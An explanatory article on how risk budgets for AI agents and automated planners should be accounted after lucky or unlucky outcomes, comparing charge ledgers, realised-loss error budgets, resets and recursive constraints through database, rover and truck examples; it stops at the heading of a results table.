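# Should an AI system's risk budget be recomputed after lucky or unlucky outcomes?

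## What is a risk budget, and what does recomputing it mean?

A risk budget caps the probability or amount of harm allowed over a stated set of actions and period. Engineers set one for a vehicle's trip, software companies set one for three months of running a service, and in 2026 several researchers proposed them for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent acts many times under one budget and usually learns after each action whether anything went wrong. People disagree about whether and how the budget should change in response.

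An agent has to make a series of irreversible changes to a live database, and its operator caps the chance of permanent data loss over the whole job at 1%. The first change carries a 0.4% risk. The agent makes it, and no data is lost. One operator will say the agent may risk 0.6% on the rest of the job, because it has used up 0.4%, and another will say 1%, because nothing happened. They may disagree about the past, but they may also have different kinds of cap in mind.

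### What the budget caps

The 1% in the example caps the probability that a catastrophe ever happens. A catastrophe here is a harm that nobody can undo and that either ends the activity or exceeds any tolerable loss. Planners call this kind of cap a chance constraint, which requires the probability of an unwanted event to stay below a stated number. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, built a flight planner that uses chance constraints. In their running example, a small personal aircraft flies from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts, and the passengers accept at most a 0.001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. That limit covers the entire flight, which counts as a failure whether it has one breach or several.

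An operator can instead cap the expected number of harms, which is the average of the possible numbers, weighted by probability. Suppose the agent manages twenty databases and one faulty script would wipe them all. A plan with a 0.5% chance of running that script has a 0.5% chance of causing any loss, but the expected number of databases lost is 0.1. The plan would satisfy a 1% chance constraint but exceed a cap of 0.01 expected losses.

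Conversely, a cap on expected cost does not necessarily cap the probability of failure, as Ono and colleagues point out. For example, a limit of $10,000 in expected damage allows a 10% chance of losing $100,000. The two caps are closer when the cost is the number of losses, because the probability of at least one loss can never exceed the expected number of losses. This is why keeping the summed risks of separate steps under 1% also keeps the chance of any loss under 1%.

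A budget can also cap the harm actually suffered. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an agent a total damage budget, say three units, and requires that no run of the task ever exceed it. The rule is strict even though only actual damage counts against the budget, because the limit must hold with probability one. With one unit left, the agent may take only actions after which it can still guarantee at most one more unit of damage. With a budget of zero, it may take no action that carries any chance of damage. A database operator who adopted that rule would have forbidden the first change, because it carried a 0.4% risk.

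Some budgets don't exactly fit any of these descriptions. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates fifty purchasing agents that share a tolerance of $250,000. On average, a quarter of a purchase's value turns out to be unrecoverable, but the account charges 52%, a level that the loss stays under 95% of the time. The charge is a deliberately pessimistic estimate rather than the average or actual loss.

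### Limits judged once and limits judged again

Someone has to decide when to check a risk budget, whatever it caps. The operator checks an ex ante limit once, at the start, by averaging over every way events may go, but rechecks a conditional limit at each point, given what has happened so far.

Suppose the agent rehearses each database change on a copy. Under an ex ante limit, the operator averages the risk over rehearsals that go smoothly and rehearsals that reveal problems. If problems are rare, a plan can meet the 1% limit even if its risk is much higher after a rehearsal that reveals one. A conditional limit rules out such a plan, because it requires the risk to be at most 1% after either result.

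Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, wrote both limits down for an agent that is unsure of its surroundings and collects rewards and costs as it goes. The usual formulation in their field puts a bound c on expected total cost, as seen from the starting point, and imposes nothing afterwards. They add a requirement for every history h that the agent might reach. Leaving out the discounting of later costs, it is

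W(h) + V(h) ≤ c,

where W(h) is the cost the agent has already run up along that history and V(h) is the cost it should expect from there on.

Under the rule "Judge the limit again at each point", the operator in the database example still has to decide whether to count the 0.4% risk already run. Ho and colleagues count it through the term W(h). W adds up the expected cost of each past step, as the agent judged it when taking the step, so a lucky result does not lower W. If W is dropped and only V(h) ≤ c is kept, the limit is still conditional, but the agent gets a fresh 1% after every change.

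Some writers call a conditional limit "ex post", which is confusing because the phrase often means judging by results. In economics, *Recursive contracts in non-convex environments* (2025) applies the label to a constraint that must hold after the current period's lottery, a randomised choice of action, has come out. Even the constraint it labels "ex-ante" takes the history up to that period as given, so it is also conditional in the sense used here. In the ordinary sense, a lottery ticket that wins was a good purchase ex post, even though it was a poor one ex ante. By that standard the first database change was fine, whatever its risk. A conditional limit applies to the risk that remains, and an operator could enforce one without grading any step by how it turned out.

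### Three ways to keep the account

The operator who answered 0.6% was keeping a charge ledger, which subtracts each step's estimated risk from the budget when the agent takes the step and never adds it back. The ledger subtracts 0.4% for the first change whether or not the data survive. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to an autonomous truck. Before each move, the planner looks for a route whose collision risk fits within the remaining budget, then subtracts the risk of the move it picks. If no route fits, the truck brakes to a stop.

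*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proposes the same bookkeeping for AI agents that create other agents, using the example of a coding agent repairing a live service. A gatekeeping program deducts from the shared budget just before an agent receives the power to do something irreversible. A request cancelled before that point uses none of the budget, but a retry after it requires a new deduction. The database agent could therefore rehearse its first change on a disconnected copy any number of times without using the budget, and the program would deduct 0.4% when the change went live. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a similar scheme in insurance terms, with a reserve that shrinks as the system releases authority to act.

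A realised-loss ledger subtracts only the harm that has occurred, so a harmless step leaves the budget unchanged. Software companies routinely use one. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company keeps its services running, describes an "error budget" that a product team and a reliability team set together each quarter. If a service must answer 99.999% of queries, its budget is the 0.001% that may fail, and a fault that causes 0.0002% to fail uses a fifth of it. A reckless release that happens to break nothing uses none of the budget, but a network outage does, even though the developers did not cause it. New releases can go out as long as some budget remains, and developers with plenty left can take more risks.

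If we apply this accounting to the database, the full 1% remains after the first change. The fit is a little awkward, because Google's budget runs down gradually through many small failures, the failed queries, whereas a budget for a single catastrophe has nothing to count until the catastrophe happens and ends the job.

The remaining possibility is a reset, in which the operator grants the full original budget again after the agent survives a step. This can happen unintentionally. Many planners plan a route, make the first move, observe the result, and then solve the whole problem again. If the engineer gives the solver the same risk limit each time, the agent gets the full budget back after every move it survives. Huang and colleagues designed their ledger because ordinary planners of this type reset the budget in this way.

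A reset and a realised-loss ledger are easy to confuse because they give the same figure after a harmless step. The figures differ after a small loss. Suppose the operator tolerates ten lost records in all, and the first change has an expected loss of four. The table gives the remaining budget under each rule.

| Records the first change destroys | Charge ledger | Realised-loss ledger | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
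| 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| 9 | 6 | 1 | 10 |

Only the realised-loss column changes with the outcome. An operator who keeps a charge ledger doesn't adjust the allowance for good or bad luck.

Under either kind of ledger, an agent has to know how much of its budget remains. Castellano and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can go left, which earns a reward and does one unit of damage, or go right and finish. The best course is to go left until the damage budget is gone and then go right. An agent that considers only its current position cannot do this, because the position looks the same every time. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which concerns agents that learn from recorded data, therefore includes the remaining budget in the information the agent uses to choose its actions.

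Budgets also refill on a schedule, whether recent outcomes were good or bad. Google sets its error budget each quarter, Mohammadi replenishes the purchasing agents' budget at the end of a fixed window, and the truck's planner can add a small fixed allowance at every time step.

### Dividing one budget among many steps

The database operator also had to decide beforehand to allot 0.4% to the first change. If the job has ten changes, equal shares would give each 0.1%, which would have ruled out the first change. Dividing one budget among steps is called risk allocation. Ono and Williams, who developed the idea in 2008, explain it with a racing car.

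A racing driver wants to reach the goal as fast as possible while keeping the chance of hitting a wall during the race below 0.1%. Steering is imprecise, so the driver keeps a safety margin from the walls, and a narrower margin means more risk. A good driver varies the margin, keeping it wide on the straights and narrow at the corner. Cutting close to the wall at the corner shortens the path, while cutting equally close on a straight carries the same risk and saves no time. In effect, the driver requires a minimum benefit for each unit of added risk, and keeps the wide margin on any stretch of track that cannot provide it.

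Each step i has its own bound δᵢ on its probability of failure, and these bounds add up to no more than the overall limit Δ. The probability that at least one step fails is never greater than the sum of the steps' individual failure probabilities (Boole's inequality), so it is at most Δ, whether or not the steps are independent.

Adding up the individual risks can overstate the total and make the system too cautious, and Ono and colleagues work out by how much. If no two failures can happen together, the sum is exact. If the failures are independent, the gap is of the order of Δ squared, where Δ is the budget, so for a 1% budget the true probability is about 0.99%. The gap is largest when every failure is really the same event. For example, if one corrupted backup would make ten database changes all fail, and nothing else could, each change might carry a 0.1% risk and the ten together still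 only 0.1%, although the ledger shows 1%.

Dividing a risk budget poorly also wastes some of it. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) compares equal shares with optimised ones in a simulated control problem. With equal shares, the true risk was far below the allotted risk because steps that stayed well clear of any boundary had shares they did not need. With optimised shares, true and allotted risk matched closely over the whole run. In the database example, an operator who finds that the seventh change is unnecessary can pass its share to the eighth, which moves risk between steps without changing the total.

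### Two senses of recomputing

"The first change went fine, so the agent can do more now" can mean two things. The speaker may want to raise the agent's allowance from 0.6% back to 1%. Or the speaker may have learned something about the changes and now think each one is less dangerous.

The second thought doesn't require a change in the budget. Suppose the operator learns from the logs of the first change that the recovery tool handles this type of edit better than anyone had assumed, and lowers the estimate for each similar change from 0.4% to 0.2%. With 0.6% left on a charge ledger, the agent can now make three more such changes instead of one. If the operator had instead found a near miss in the logs and raised the estimate to 0.7%, the agent couldn't make any, though the balance would still be 0.6%.

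*CENTRY* (2026), a proposed system for monitoring the risk of AI systems, sets fixed maximum risks for a system's data, hardware and models. It separately uses Bayesian estimates, revised as evidence comes in, to work out how much of each allowance the system is using at a given moment. The truck planner of Huang and colleagues handles both the budget and the estimates in a single loop. It subtracts the risk of the chosen move from the budget, then uses the newest sensor reading to update its beliefs about where the other vehicles are. A reassuring reading can lower the estimated risk of the next move, but it does not restore what was subtracted for the last one.

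## Does surviving a risky step free up budget for later steps?

Surviving a risky step frees almost none of the budget if the budget caps the chance of a catastrophe, but a harmless step leaves the whole budget available if it caps the harm actually suffered.

Suppose 10,000 operators run the database job from the earlier example, with its 1% cap and its 0.4% risk on the first change. The cap allows about 100 of them to lose data at some point, and about 40 lose it at the first change. To stay within the cap, no more than about 60 of the remaining 9,960 can lose data later. Each of them may therefore still run a risk of about 0.602% (60 out of 9,960).

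### The survival formula

Let e be the budget, p the risk of the first step, and b the total risk of everything afterwards for an agent that survives it. The chance of a catastrophe at any point is p + (1 − p)b. The later risk is multiplied by 1 − p because it matters only if the agent gets that far. Requiring the total to be at most e gives

b ≤ (e − p) / (1 − p).

A charge ledger would leave 0.6% instead of 0.602%. The ledger is slightly too strict because it adds the two risks as if an agent could lose the same data twice. The operator could have calculated the extra 0.002 of a percentage point before the first change, so it isn't a reward for good luck. It is also far smaller than the likely error in the 0.4% estimate. The correction matters only for very large risks. With a 50% budget and a 40% first step, an agent that survives the step can take a further 16.7% risk under the formula,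 compared with 10% under a charge ledger.

In *Vulcan*, Ayton and Williams (2018) apply the same reasoning at every step of a long plan. Their motivating example is an underwater vehicle exploring the oceans of Jupiter's moon Europa, which may hit an obstacle whenever it takes a sample close to one. The risk from any point in the mission is the immediate risk of the next action plus the later risk from each safe state it might lead to, weighted by the probability of reaching that state. Failed states add no later risk because Ayton and Williams treat any failure as the end of the mission.

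### What repeated resets allow

An operator who resets the budget gives each of the 9,960 survivors a new 1% risk budget. About 100 of them then lose data, in addition to the first 40, so the overall risk is 1.4%.

Risk accumulates when the budget is reset after each stage the agent survives. If the agent uses its full budget e in each of n stages, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 1% budget, that is about 9.6% after ten stages and 63% after a hundred. Each reset may look harmless because the operator can truthfully say that the next stage carries only a 1% risk.

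Giving each stage a smaller budget doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose a truck's trip has 100 steps and a 1% cap on the risk of collision. The planner looks ten steps ahead, so the engineer allows each plan 0.1%, which is the right share for ten steps. But the truck carries out only the first step of each plan before the planner makes a new one with another 0.1%. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the planner can put the entire allowance on the first step every time. The allotted risk over the trip then adds up to 10%, which is the cap multiplied by the number of steps the planner looks ahead.

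### Risk that was planned but never taken

If a later change turns out to be unnecessary, the operator can still reassign the share of the risk budget set aside for it, because none of the 10,000 operators loses data through a change they don't make. The first change is different because about 40 of them did lose data through it, even though this operator didn't.

The truck planner of Huang and colleagues makes this distinction automatically, since it subtracts from the budget only the risk of the move it executes. That risk includes a collision during the move and a collision during an emergency stop immediately afterwards, which the truck would make if the planner then found no acceptable route. The planner doesn't restore the second part to the budget if the truck drives on without stopping, so its accounting is conservative.

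Whether an unused backup plan frees up budget depends on how the operator counted its risk. Suppose the total budget is 1%, and the agent will attempt a repair with a 0.3% risk only if a rehearsal fails, which happens one time in ten. An operator who set aside the full 0.3% can release it for other changes when the rehearsal succeeds. An operator who counted the repair at its average contribution of 0.03%, and planned other changes up to 0.97%, has nothing to release. That plan allows a total risk of 1.27% after a failed rehearsal, so it averages 1% only if the agent stays at 0.97% after a successful one.

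### Why the average has to hold

A short proof shows why. Let F be the event that a catastrophe happens at some point during the job. After the first step the operator learns one of several things, h, each with probability q(h). By the law of total probability,

P(F) = Σ q(h) · P(F | h).

The left side is the risk estimated at the start. The right side is the average of the risks estimated after each possible piece of news, weighted by how likely that news was. For a fixed plan the two sides are always equal, so good news can lower the risk in one branch only if other news would have raised it in another.

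Learning whether the risky step succeeded changes the estimated risk, but the average over both outcomes stays at 1%. In 0.4% of cases the data are already gone and the risk is now 100%. In the other 99.6% it has dropped to 0.602%. If an operator raises the risk back to 1% after a success, the average rises to 1.4%, because nothing can lower the 100% in the cases where the step failed.

Now suppose the agent first runs a harmless rehearsal, which is equally likely to go smoothly or to reveal problems. The rest of the plan carries a 0.2% risk if the rehearsal goes smoothly and a 1.8% risk if it reveals problems. The average is 1%, so the plan meets a 1% ex ante limit, but it breaks a 1% conditional limit because the risk is 1.8% once problems have appeared.

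Under the ex ante limit, the operator may divide the allowance unevenly between the branches, for example 0.6% and 1.4%, or even 1.8% after a smooth rehearsal and 0.2% after a troubled one. But the operator has to set both figures before the rehearsal. Suppose an operator plans to accept 0.2% after a smooth rehearsal and 1.8% after a troubled one, then raises the 0.2% to 1% once the rehearsal goes smoothly. That policy has an average risk of 1.4%. The excess won't be visible in that run, because the troubled rehearsal never happened.

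Ayton and Williams's planning algorithm rules out such trades by checking every safe path separately. If S is the chance of surviving all the actions on a path, the algorithm computes (1 − S)/S for that path and counts failed paths as zero. They prove that the average of these numbers over all paths equals the risk judged at the start, so if every path is within the limit, the whole plan is too.

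The check is stricter than necessary. With a fixed 1% limit, it would reject the plan with branches of 0.2% and 1.8%, even though its average risk is acceptable. But the check lets the planner judge each path without knowing what the agent would do on the others. On problems small enough to solve exactly, the resulting plans earned a few percent less reward than the best possible ones, and the algorithm ran 50 to 600 times faster than methods that explore every state.

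*Beyond Hard Constraints* takes the opposite approach for caps on expected cost and gives different branches different budgets. Suppose the operator allows ten lost records on average, and the first change uses four, which leaves six. The remaining work then turns out to be either easy or hard, with equal probability. Even the most careful agent will lose at least one more record on average if the work is easy, and at least seven if it is hard. If both branches get a budget of six, the agent can't stay within it when the work is hard.

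The method gives each branch the minimum it needs plus the same slack. The minimum expected total is eight records, four for the first change and an average of four afterwards, so the slack is two. The easy branch therefore gets three records and the hard branch gets nine, an average of six. In this example, the agent gets a larger budget after bad luck than after good luck. The paper proves that an agent following these budgets keeps its expected total cost within the original cap. In a simulated grid world with random movement, the method stayed within the cap and earned slightly less reward than the best possible plan.

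### Caps on harm actually suffered

By contrast, an error budget counts only failures that happen. A service with a 99.9% availability target may be down for 0.1% of the time, which is 43.2 minutes in 30 days, the monthly figure in Google's *Availability Table*.

Suppose a team makes ten risky releases in the first ten days of a month and none of them causes an outage. It still has 43.2 minutes of allowed downtime for the remaining twenty days. If it uses all of them, its customers will have had exactly as much downtime as the target permits. The good luck therefore left more of the budget for later releases. The cap applies to the month that took place, so the team doesn't need to average over months that might have gone worse.

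Google wants its teams to use most of the allowance. It aims to exceed an availability target only slightly, because extra reliability would waste opportunities to add features or cut costs.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out rules for an imaginary online game. If the game receives a million requests in four weeks, a 99.9% target allows 1,000 errors. When a team has exceeded its budget over the preceding four weeks, it halts all releases except urgent fixes and security patches until the service is back within its target. Any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget, here 200 errors, requires a written review, however much of the budget is left.

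The halt applies whether the team was careless or unlucky, but the cause affects what the developers do next. If their own bug used up the budget, they must work on reliability. If a company-wide network problem did, they may keep developing new features but can't release them yet.

Google's engineers can also disregard a past loss when they expect few more like it. In an example from Google Cloud, an outage used 70% of a 30-day budget, about 30 of the 43.2 minutes. Together with the usual background errors, this put the service over its limit. But if the reliability team considers that type of fault rare enough, or thinks it has dealt with it adequately, it can declare the service back within its target and let releases continue.

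One reason for leniency is that halting releases is also risky. Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing features during a freeze, the changes pile up, and a series of broken releases is almost inevitable when the freeze ends.

Tracking past losses doesn't by itself limit the size of the next risk. A team with all 43.2 minutes of its downtime budget left might make a release that has a 1% chance of causing a ten-hour outage. The expected downtime is only six minutes, but the outage would use almost fourteen times the entire budget. To rule out such a release, the team has to compare the remaining budget with the downtime the release could cause.

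### Remaining budgets in reinforcement learning

Some methods in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error to earn rewards, make that comparison. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give the agent a safety budget d and let it observe how much remains. Leaving out discounting, the remaining budget z changes after each step according to

z(next) = z − l,

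where l is the safety cost incurred on that step. In one test the agent swings up a pendulum and incurs a cost only while the pendulum is inside a danger zone. A swing that narrowly misses the zone is free.

An agent with its full budget left still can't take reckless risks. Once z falls below zero, the method replaces the ordinary cost of each step with a penalty, which is infinite in the theory and a large number in practice. The agent learns to anticipate this penalty, so it avoids actions that might lead it to exceed the budget. With an infinite penalty, any policy that solves the problem at finite cost stays within the budget with probability one.

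In the pendulum test, Sootla and colleagues applied Sauté RL to three standard learning algorithms, and every test run stayed within the budget. Some runs of conventional methods, which limit the average cost, exceeded the budget. On a more complicated navigation task, a few Sauté RL runs also exceeded it, so the trained agents don't always meet the theoretical guarantee.

In another experiment, Sootla and colleagues hid the remaining budget from an agent balancing a double pendulum. The agent left much of the budget unused and did its task considerably worse than when it was given that information.

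Castellano and colleagues give an agent a damage budget that falls by one only when damage occurs, and they calculate the smallest budget with which it can safely take a given action. For each state the action could lead to, they take the smallest budget the agent would need from then on and add one if damage could occur on the way there. The required budget is the largest of these totals. The calculation doesn't use probabilities, so a one-in-a-million chance of damage requires as much budget as an even chance.

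Suppose an agent has a budget of one unit of damage. It can repeat an action that has a 1% chance of doing one unit of damage, and it can stop at any time. The rule lets it continue until damage occurs. If it makes up to a hundred attempts, the chance of damage is 63%, the same as after a hundred resets of a 1% budget. The cap still holds, because the total damage never exceeds one unit.

A cap on actual damage is reasonable if one unit of damage is a dented bumper. If one unit is the destruction of the database, a budget of one permits the catastrophe and a budget of zero forbids every action that carries any chance of it. No budget in between limits that chance to 1%. An operator who wants that limit needs a cap on probability, and the 0.4% risk already taken counts against it.

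Later methods have often kept the running balance but changed the rules around it. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one successor, Simmer, which adjusts the budget on a schedule. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the probability-one requirement itself can cause trouble for dynamic programming, which much of reinforcement learning relies on to work out the value of a decision from the values of the situations that follow it.

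Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, replace the infinite penalty with a bounded one and let the agent build up a surplus. Each step either adds to the surplus or uses some of it, and the agent incurs no penalty until its total violations exceed its total surplus. An agent with a surplus of 50 units can therefore commit 50 units of violations without penalty. They prove that, with high probability, the net violation over T steps grows roughly no faster than the square root of T, so the average per step shrinks towards zero.

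Their approach suits limits on long-run averages. In one of their examples, the goal is to save a wireless transmitter's power while keeping its average delay below a limit, so a fast transmission can make up for a slow one. But a year of harmless database changes can't make up for a destroyed database.

For tasks such as avoiding collisions, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that limiting the expected cost of a whole run is not enough, because a single violation can be catastrophic. It instead develops a safety filter meant to keep the agent in states from which it can remain safe.

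### Why a full balance gives no warning of a catastrophe

Error budgets work well when failures are frequent, visible and recoverable. If a service is allowed 1,000 errors in four weeks, its team gets regular evidence of how often it fails. If a new release doubles the error rate, the team can see the budget shrinking faster and withdraw the release long before the budget runs out, when most of the harm hasn't happened yet. Users can repeat the requests that failed.

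A single catastrophe offers no such signal. Suppose an agent is limited to a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per step but actually runs a 1% risk. It still has about a 90% chance of completing ten steps without one. If it does, a ledger of realised losses will show a full budget after every step, just as it would for an agent that kept to its limit.

Google recognises that error counts can miss differences in harm. In a contacts application, a fault that stops profile pictures from loading might produce as many errors as one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else. Engineers should fix the first quickly, but taking the entire service down would be appropriate for the second.

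By 2024 Google's reliability engineers had begun to look beyond error budgets. Falzone and Treynor Sloss of Google, writing for the computing association USENIX, explain that error budgets worked well for simple web services, but that the company's products now face losses that must never occur, including privacy breaches and data loss. These losses have "error budgets of zero". Falzone and Treynor Sloss also point out that engineers learn from past failures, so successful prevention leaves them with fewer to learn from.

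They illustrate the problem with an incident from 2021. Google uses an automatic program to reduce the computing quota of services that don't need all of it. The program received a figure for a critical service's resource use that was far too low, so it calculated a quota well below what the service needed. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it didn't notify anyone. The pending cut caused no errors during those weeks, so an error budget would not have revealed the problem. Then the cut took effect and caused a significant outage.

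## Why can a limit set only at the start permit large risks after bad luck?

A limit set only at the start caps the average risk across good and bad luck, so a plan can meet it and still take a large risk whenever luck is bad. Ho and colleagues illustrate this with a rover in a cave.

The rover has to get through one of two tunnels. Driving over rocks does 10 units of damage to its wheels, and the operator caps its expected damage at 5. Tunnel A has a 50% chance of being rocky. On the way there, the rover gets a terrain reading that is correct 80% of the time. If the reading shows rocks, tunnel A has an 80% chance of being rocky, so the expected damage from entering it is 8. If the reading shows clear ground, the expected damage is 2.

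In a simplified version of the problem, the rover can either go straight through tunnel B, taking 5 units of damage and earning a reward of 10, or drive up to tunnel A and take the reading. Going through tunnel A earns 12, whether or not there are rocks. After the reading, the rover can still turn away from tunnel A and stay within its limit, but it earns less.

### Why the best plan enters the rocky tunnel

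The plan with the highest expected reward enters tunnel A whatever the reading shows. Its expected damage is 8 after a rocky reading and 2 after a clear one. The two readings are equally likely, so the expected damage at the start is 5, which is exactly the limit. The 3 below the limit after a clear reading offsets the 3 above it after a rocky one.

The plan gains nothing from the sensor. A rover that entered tunnel A without the reading would have a 50% chance of 10 units of damage, which is also 5 on average. The rover could use the reading to avoid the more dangerous half of the cases, but the plan meets the limit without avoiding them.

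Suppose the reading shows rocks and the planner solves the problem again from there. The rover has no damage yet, so the limit is still 5. The expected damage from entering tunnel A is 8, so under the new plan the rover turns away. This reverses the original choice, even though the first plan had already taken this reading into account.

A rover that will turn away half the time would do better to take tunnel B from the start. In simulations, the rover that replanned earned 6.12 on average, compared with 10 for tunnel B and 12 for the original plan.

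Ho and colleagues call the original plan's behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". In half of all runs, the rover exceeds the limit to earn more reward, although it could have stayed within the limit. They accept that the plan is mathematically correct. An operator who has a thousand rovers and cares only about total wheel damage might prefer it, because the damage averages 5 per rover and the reward is higher. But it is a poor plan for someone who depends on one rover and has just seen a rocky reading.

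An agent can also exploit the average with a coin toss. Suppose a database change carries a 2% risk and the limit is 1%. If the agent tosses a coin and makes the change only on heads, the risk judged from the start is 1%, so the plan meets the limit even though the change itself is no safer. Ho and colleagues find that the best plans under a limit set only at the start often randomise in this way between a plan that exceeds the limit and one that stays within it. Banning randomisation wouldn't solve the problem, because the rover's plan doesn't involve any.

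### Rarer bad luck permits larger risks

The rover's bad luck was as likely as its good luck, which kept the excess small. Suppose instead that bad news arrives with a small probability q, and that the plan runs a risk g otherwise. An ex ante limit e then permits a risk after the bad news of up to

(e − (1 − q)g) / q.

Suppose a rehearsal of the database job, which has a 1% risk cap, reveals serious corruption one time in a hundred. If the plan runs a 0.5% risk in the other 99 cases, the cap permits a 50.5% risk once the agent has found the corruption. If the corruption turns up only one time in two hundred, the formula gives more than 100%, so the agent could go ahead even if it were certain to destroy the data, and the plan would still meet the 1% cap.

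### Haviv's example

The rover's reversal violates Bellman's principle of optimality, which planners usually rely on. Under this principle, the rest of an optimal plan is also optimal from wherever the first step leads. For example, if the fastest route from Paris to Rome passes through Milan, the part from Milan to Rome is the fastest route between those two cities. Planners can therefore work backwards from the end and solve each part only once.

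Moshe Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that the principle can fail when a problem limits an average. In its example, a process runs indefinitely and may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states on average. It has a 50% chance of entering a regime that earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise, it reaches a choice between two actions. Action *a* earns $10 a step and leads to bad states 5% of the time, while action *b* earns $20 a step and leads to them 10% of the time.

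Judged from the start, action *a* gives an average risk of 12.5%, which just meets the limit, and action *b* gives 15%, so the only permissible plan chooses *a*. But someone who began at the decision point would choose *b*, which gives twice the reward and whose risk from there is well below 12.5%.

Unlike the rover, which takes too much risk after bad luck, Haviv's process requires too much caution after good luck, because of a bad regime that it has already escaped.

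Neither plan is time-consistent. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) defines a time-consistent policy as one whose remaining part is optimal at every stage, given the history so far. Chong and colleagues, in their study of Haviv's example, quote a stricter definition, under which the best decision must not depend on scenarios that can no longer happen.

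### Repairs that change the limit or the promise

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) restores a form of Bellman's principle by changing the limit at later states. In Haviv's example, the bad regime contributes half of 20%, or 10 percentage points, to the average. That leaves 2.5 points for the half of cases that reach the decision point, so the limit there becomes 5%. Only action *a* meets this limit, and the original plan is optimal for the revised problem. The calculation is the same as in the survival formula.

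The repair makes the plan consistent but no more sensible. Chong and colleagues show this with a person who wants to limit the time spent broke before retirement to 30% on average. If the person wins a lottery, they can squander the money or save it. Without a win, the best permissible choice leaves them broke 20% of the time, which is 10 percentage points below the limit. If the chance of winning is one in a hundred, the revised limit for a winner is 1,020% of the time, which rules out nothing. The best plan is then to squander the winnings, because a win is so unlikely that being broke afterward barely affects the average.

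*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* points to a similar weakness. It starts with a policy that no other policy uniformly beats, then constructs new risk measures for the later stages that make the policy time-consistent. A planner can therefore obtain consistency by changing the later risk measures, so consistency alone doesn't make a plan safe.

This repair also faces an objection of principle, that a safety guarantee shouldn't change with past outcomes. If a 12.5% risk is tolerable for people exposed to the process, it is hard to explain to them why 10% is too much on the grounds that something worse might have happened earlier.

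One remedy consistent with this objection keeps the same limit in every state but gives each state its own penalty for risk. It treats planning as a game in which a planner chooses actions to minimise cost and an opponent sets the penalties. Where the risk exceeds the limit, the opponent can raise the penalty indefinitely, so the planner must avoid that choice. Where the risk is within the limit, the opponent does best to set the penalty to zero. At Haviv's decision point, both actions are within 12.5%, so risk carries no penalty there and the planner picks *b*. At the start, the calculation counts only the 10 points from the bad regime, which is also within the limit, so the planner still picks *b*.

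Haviv proposed requiring almost every run to meet the limit, rather than the average over runs. This would stop the lottery winner from squandering the money. But no plan can meet that requirement in Haviv's example, because half of all runs enter the 20% regime under every plan. Chong and colleagues therefore advise planners to constrain only the consequences of decisions. With no limit on the bad regime and a 12.5% limit on what follows each action, *b* is the best choice both from the start and from the decision point.

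Both the separate penalties and Chong and colleagues' advice can lead an operator to break a promise made at the outset. If the process takes action *b*, it spends 15% of its time in bad states on average, which is too much if the operator promised 12.5%. This drawback doesn't apply if the operator only wanted a standard for each decision.

### A bound that falls with every action

Ho and colleagues keep the original promise and tighten it with their recursive constraint, which counts past expected damage as well as future. To plan with it, they turn it into a running bound d on future expected damage. The bound starts at the original limit. Leaving out discounting, each action lowers it according to

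d(next) = d − C(b, a),

where C(b, a) is the damage the agent expected from action a, given its beliefs b when it acted. An action is admissible only if its own expected damage, together with that of everything planned after it, is at most d.

Driving up to tunnel A carries no expected damage, so the rover's bound is still 5 when the reading arrives. After a rocky reading, the expected damage of going through is 8, which is over the bound, and after a clear one it is 2, which is within the bound. Suppose the reading is clear, the rover goes through, and there is more cave beyond. Its bound is now 3 whether or not it hit any rocks, because the bound works as a charge ledger, which subtracts the expected damage rather than the actual damage.

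The constraint also rules out the coin toss, because every action the agent might choose must satisfy the bound on its own. Ho and colleagues prove that if any admissible plan exists, at least one of the best plans is not randomised.

Discounting can weaken the rule. Many planning methods give later damage less weight, for example by multiplying it by 0.95 for each step of delay. The full version of the formula then divides the bound by 0.95 at every step. If waiting carries no penalty, a rover that has just received a rocky reading could wait ten steps while its bound grows from 5 to 8.35, then enter tunnel A. Ho and colleagues use almost no discounting in the cave example. An operator who wants a fixed cap on lifetime damage should do the same.

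Gan and Mandal (2026) use a looser conditional limit in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. After every history, the expected future cost must stay within a limit that depends only on the current state, as though the process were starting again. In one of their examples, a robot reaches a crowded area, and the people nearby need protection from then on, however safe the trip looked at the start.

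Suppose the first change in the database job carries a 0.4% risk, and a rehearsal afterwards is equally likely to go smoothly or badly. Under a 1% ex ante limit, the agent could run a 1.2% risk after a bad rehearsal if it ran none after a smooth one. With a 1% limit in every state, Gan and Mandal's rule would allow at most 1% after a bad rehearsal. If the agent used all of that, it could run at most 0.2% after a smooth one, because the ex ante limit still applies. The recursive constraint would allow at most 0.6% after either.

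An agent following Gan and Mandal's rule has to remember the limits set at earlier states. In their example, two starting states lead to the same third state, where the agent can earn a reward at a cost of 1. One starting state permits that cost and the other permits none. An agent that remembers where it started can take the reward when the cost is permitted, while one that looks only at its current state must always refuse it. If an engineer replans from the current state and drops the earlier limits, the rule becomes one that resets the budget.

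### What the stricter rule cost in tests

Ho and colleagues compared their recursive method with several planners that use an ex ante limit. The table gives results for a near-optimal ex ante planner, the same planner replanning at every step, and the recursive method. A run counts as over the limit if the running bound d ever falls below zero, which never happened with the recursive method.

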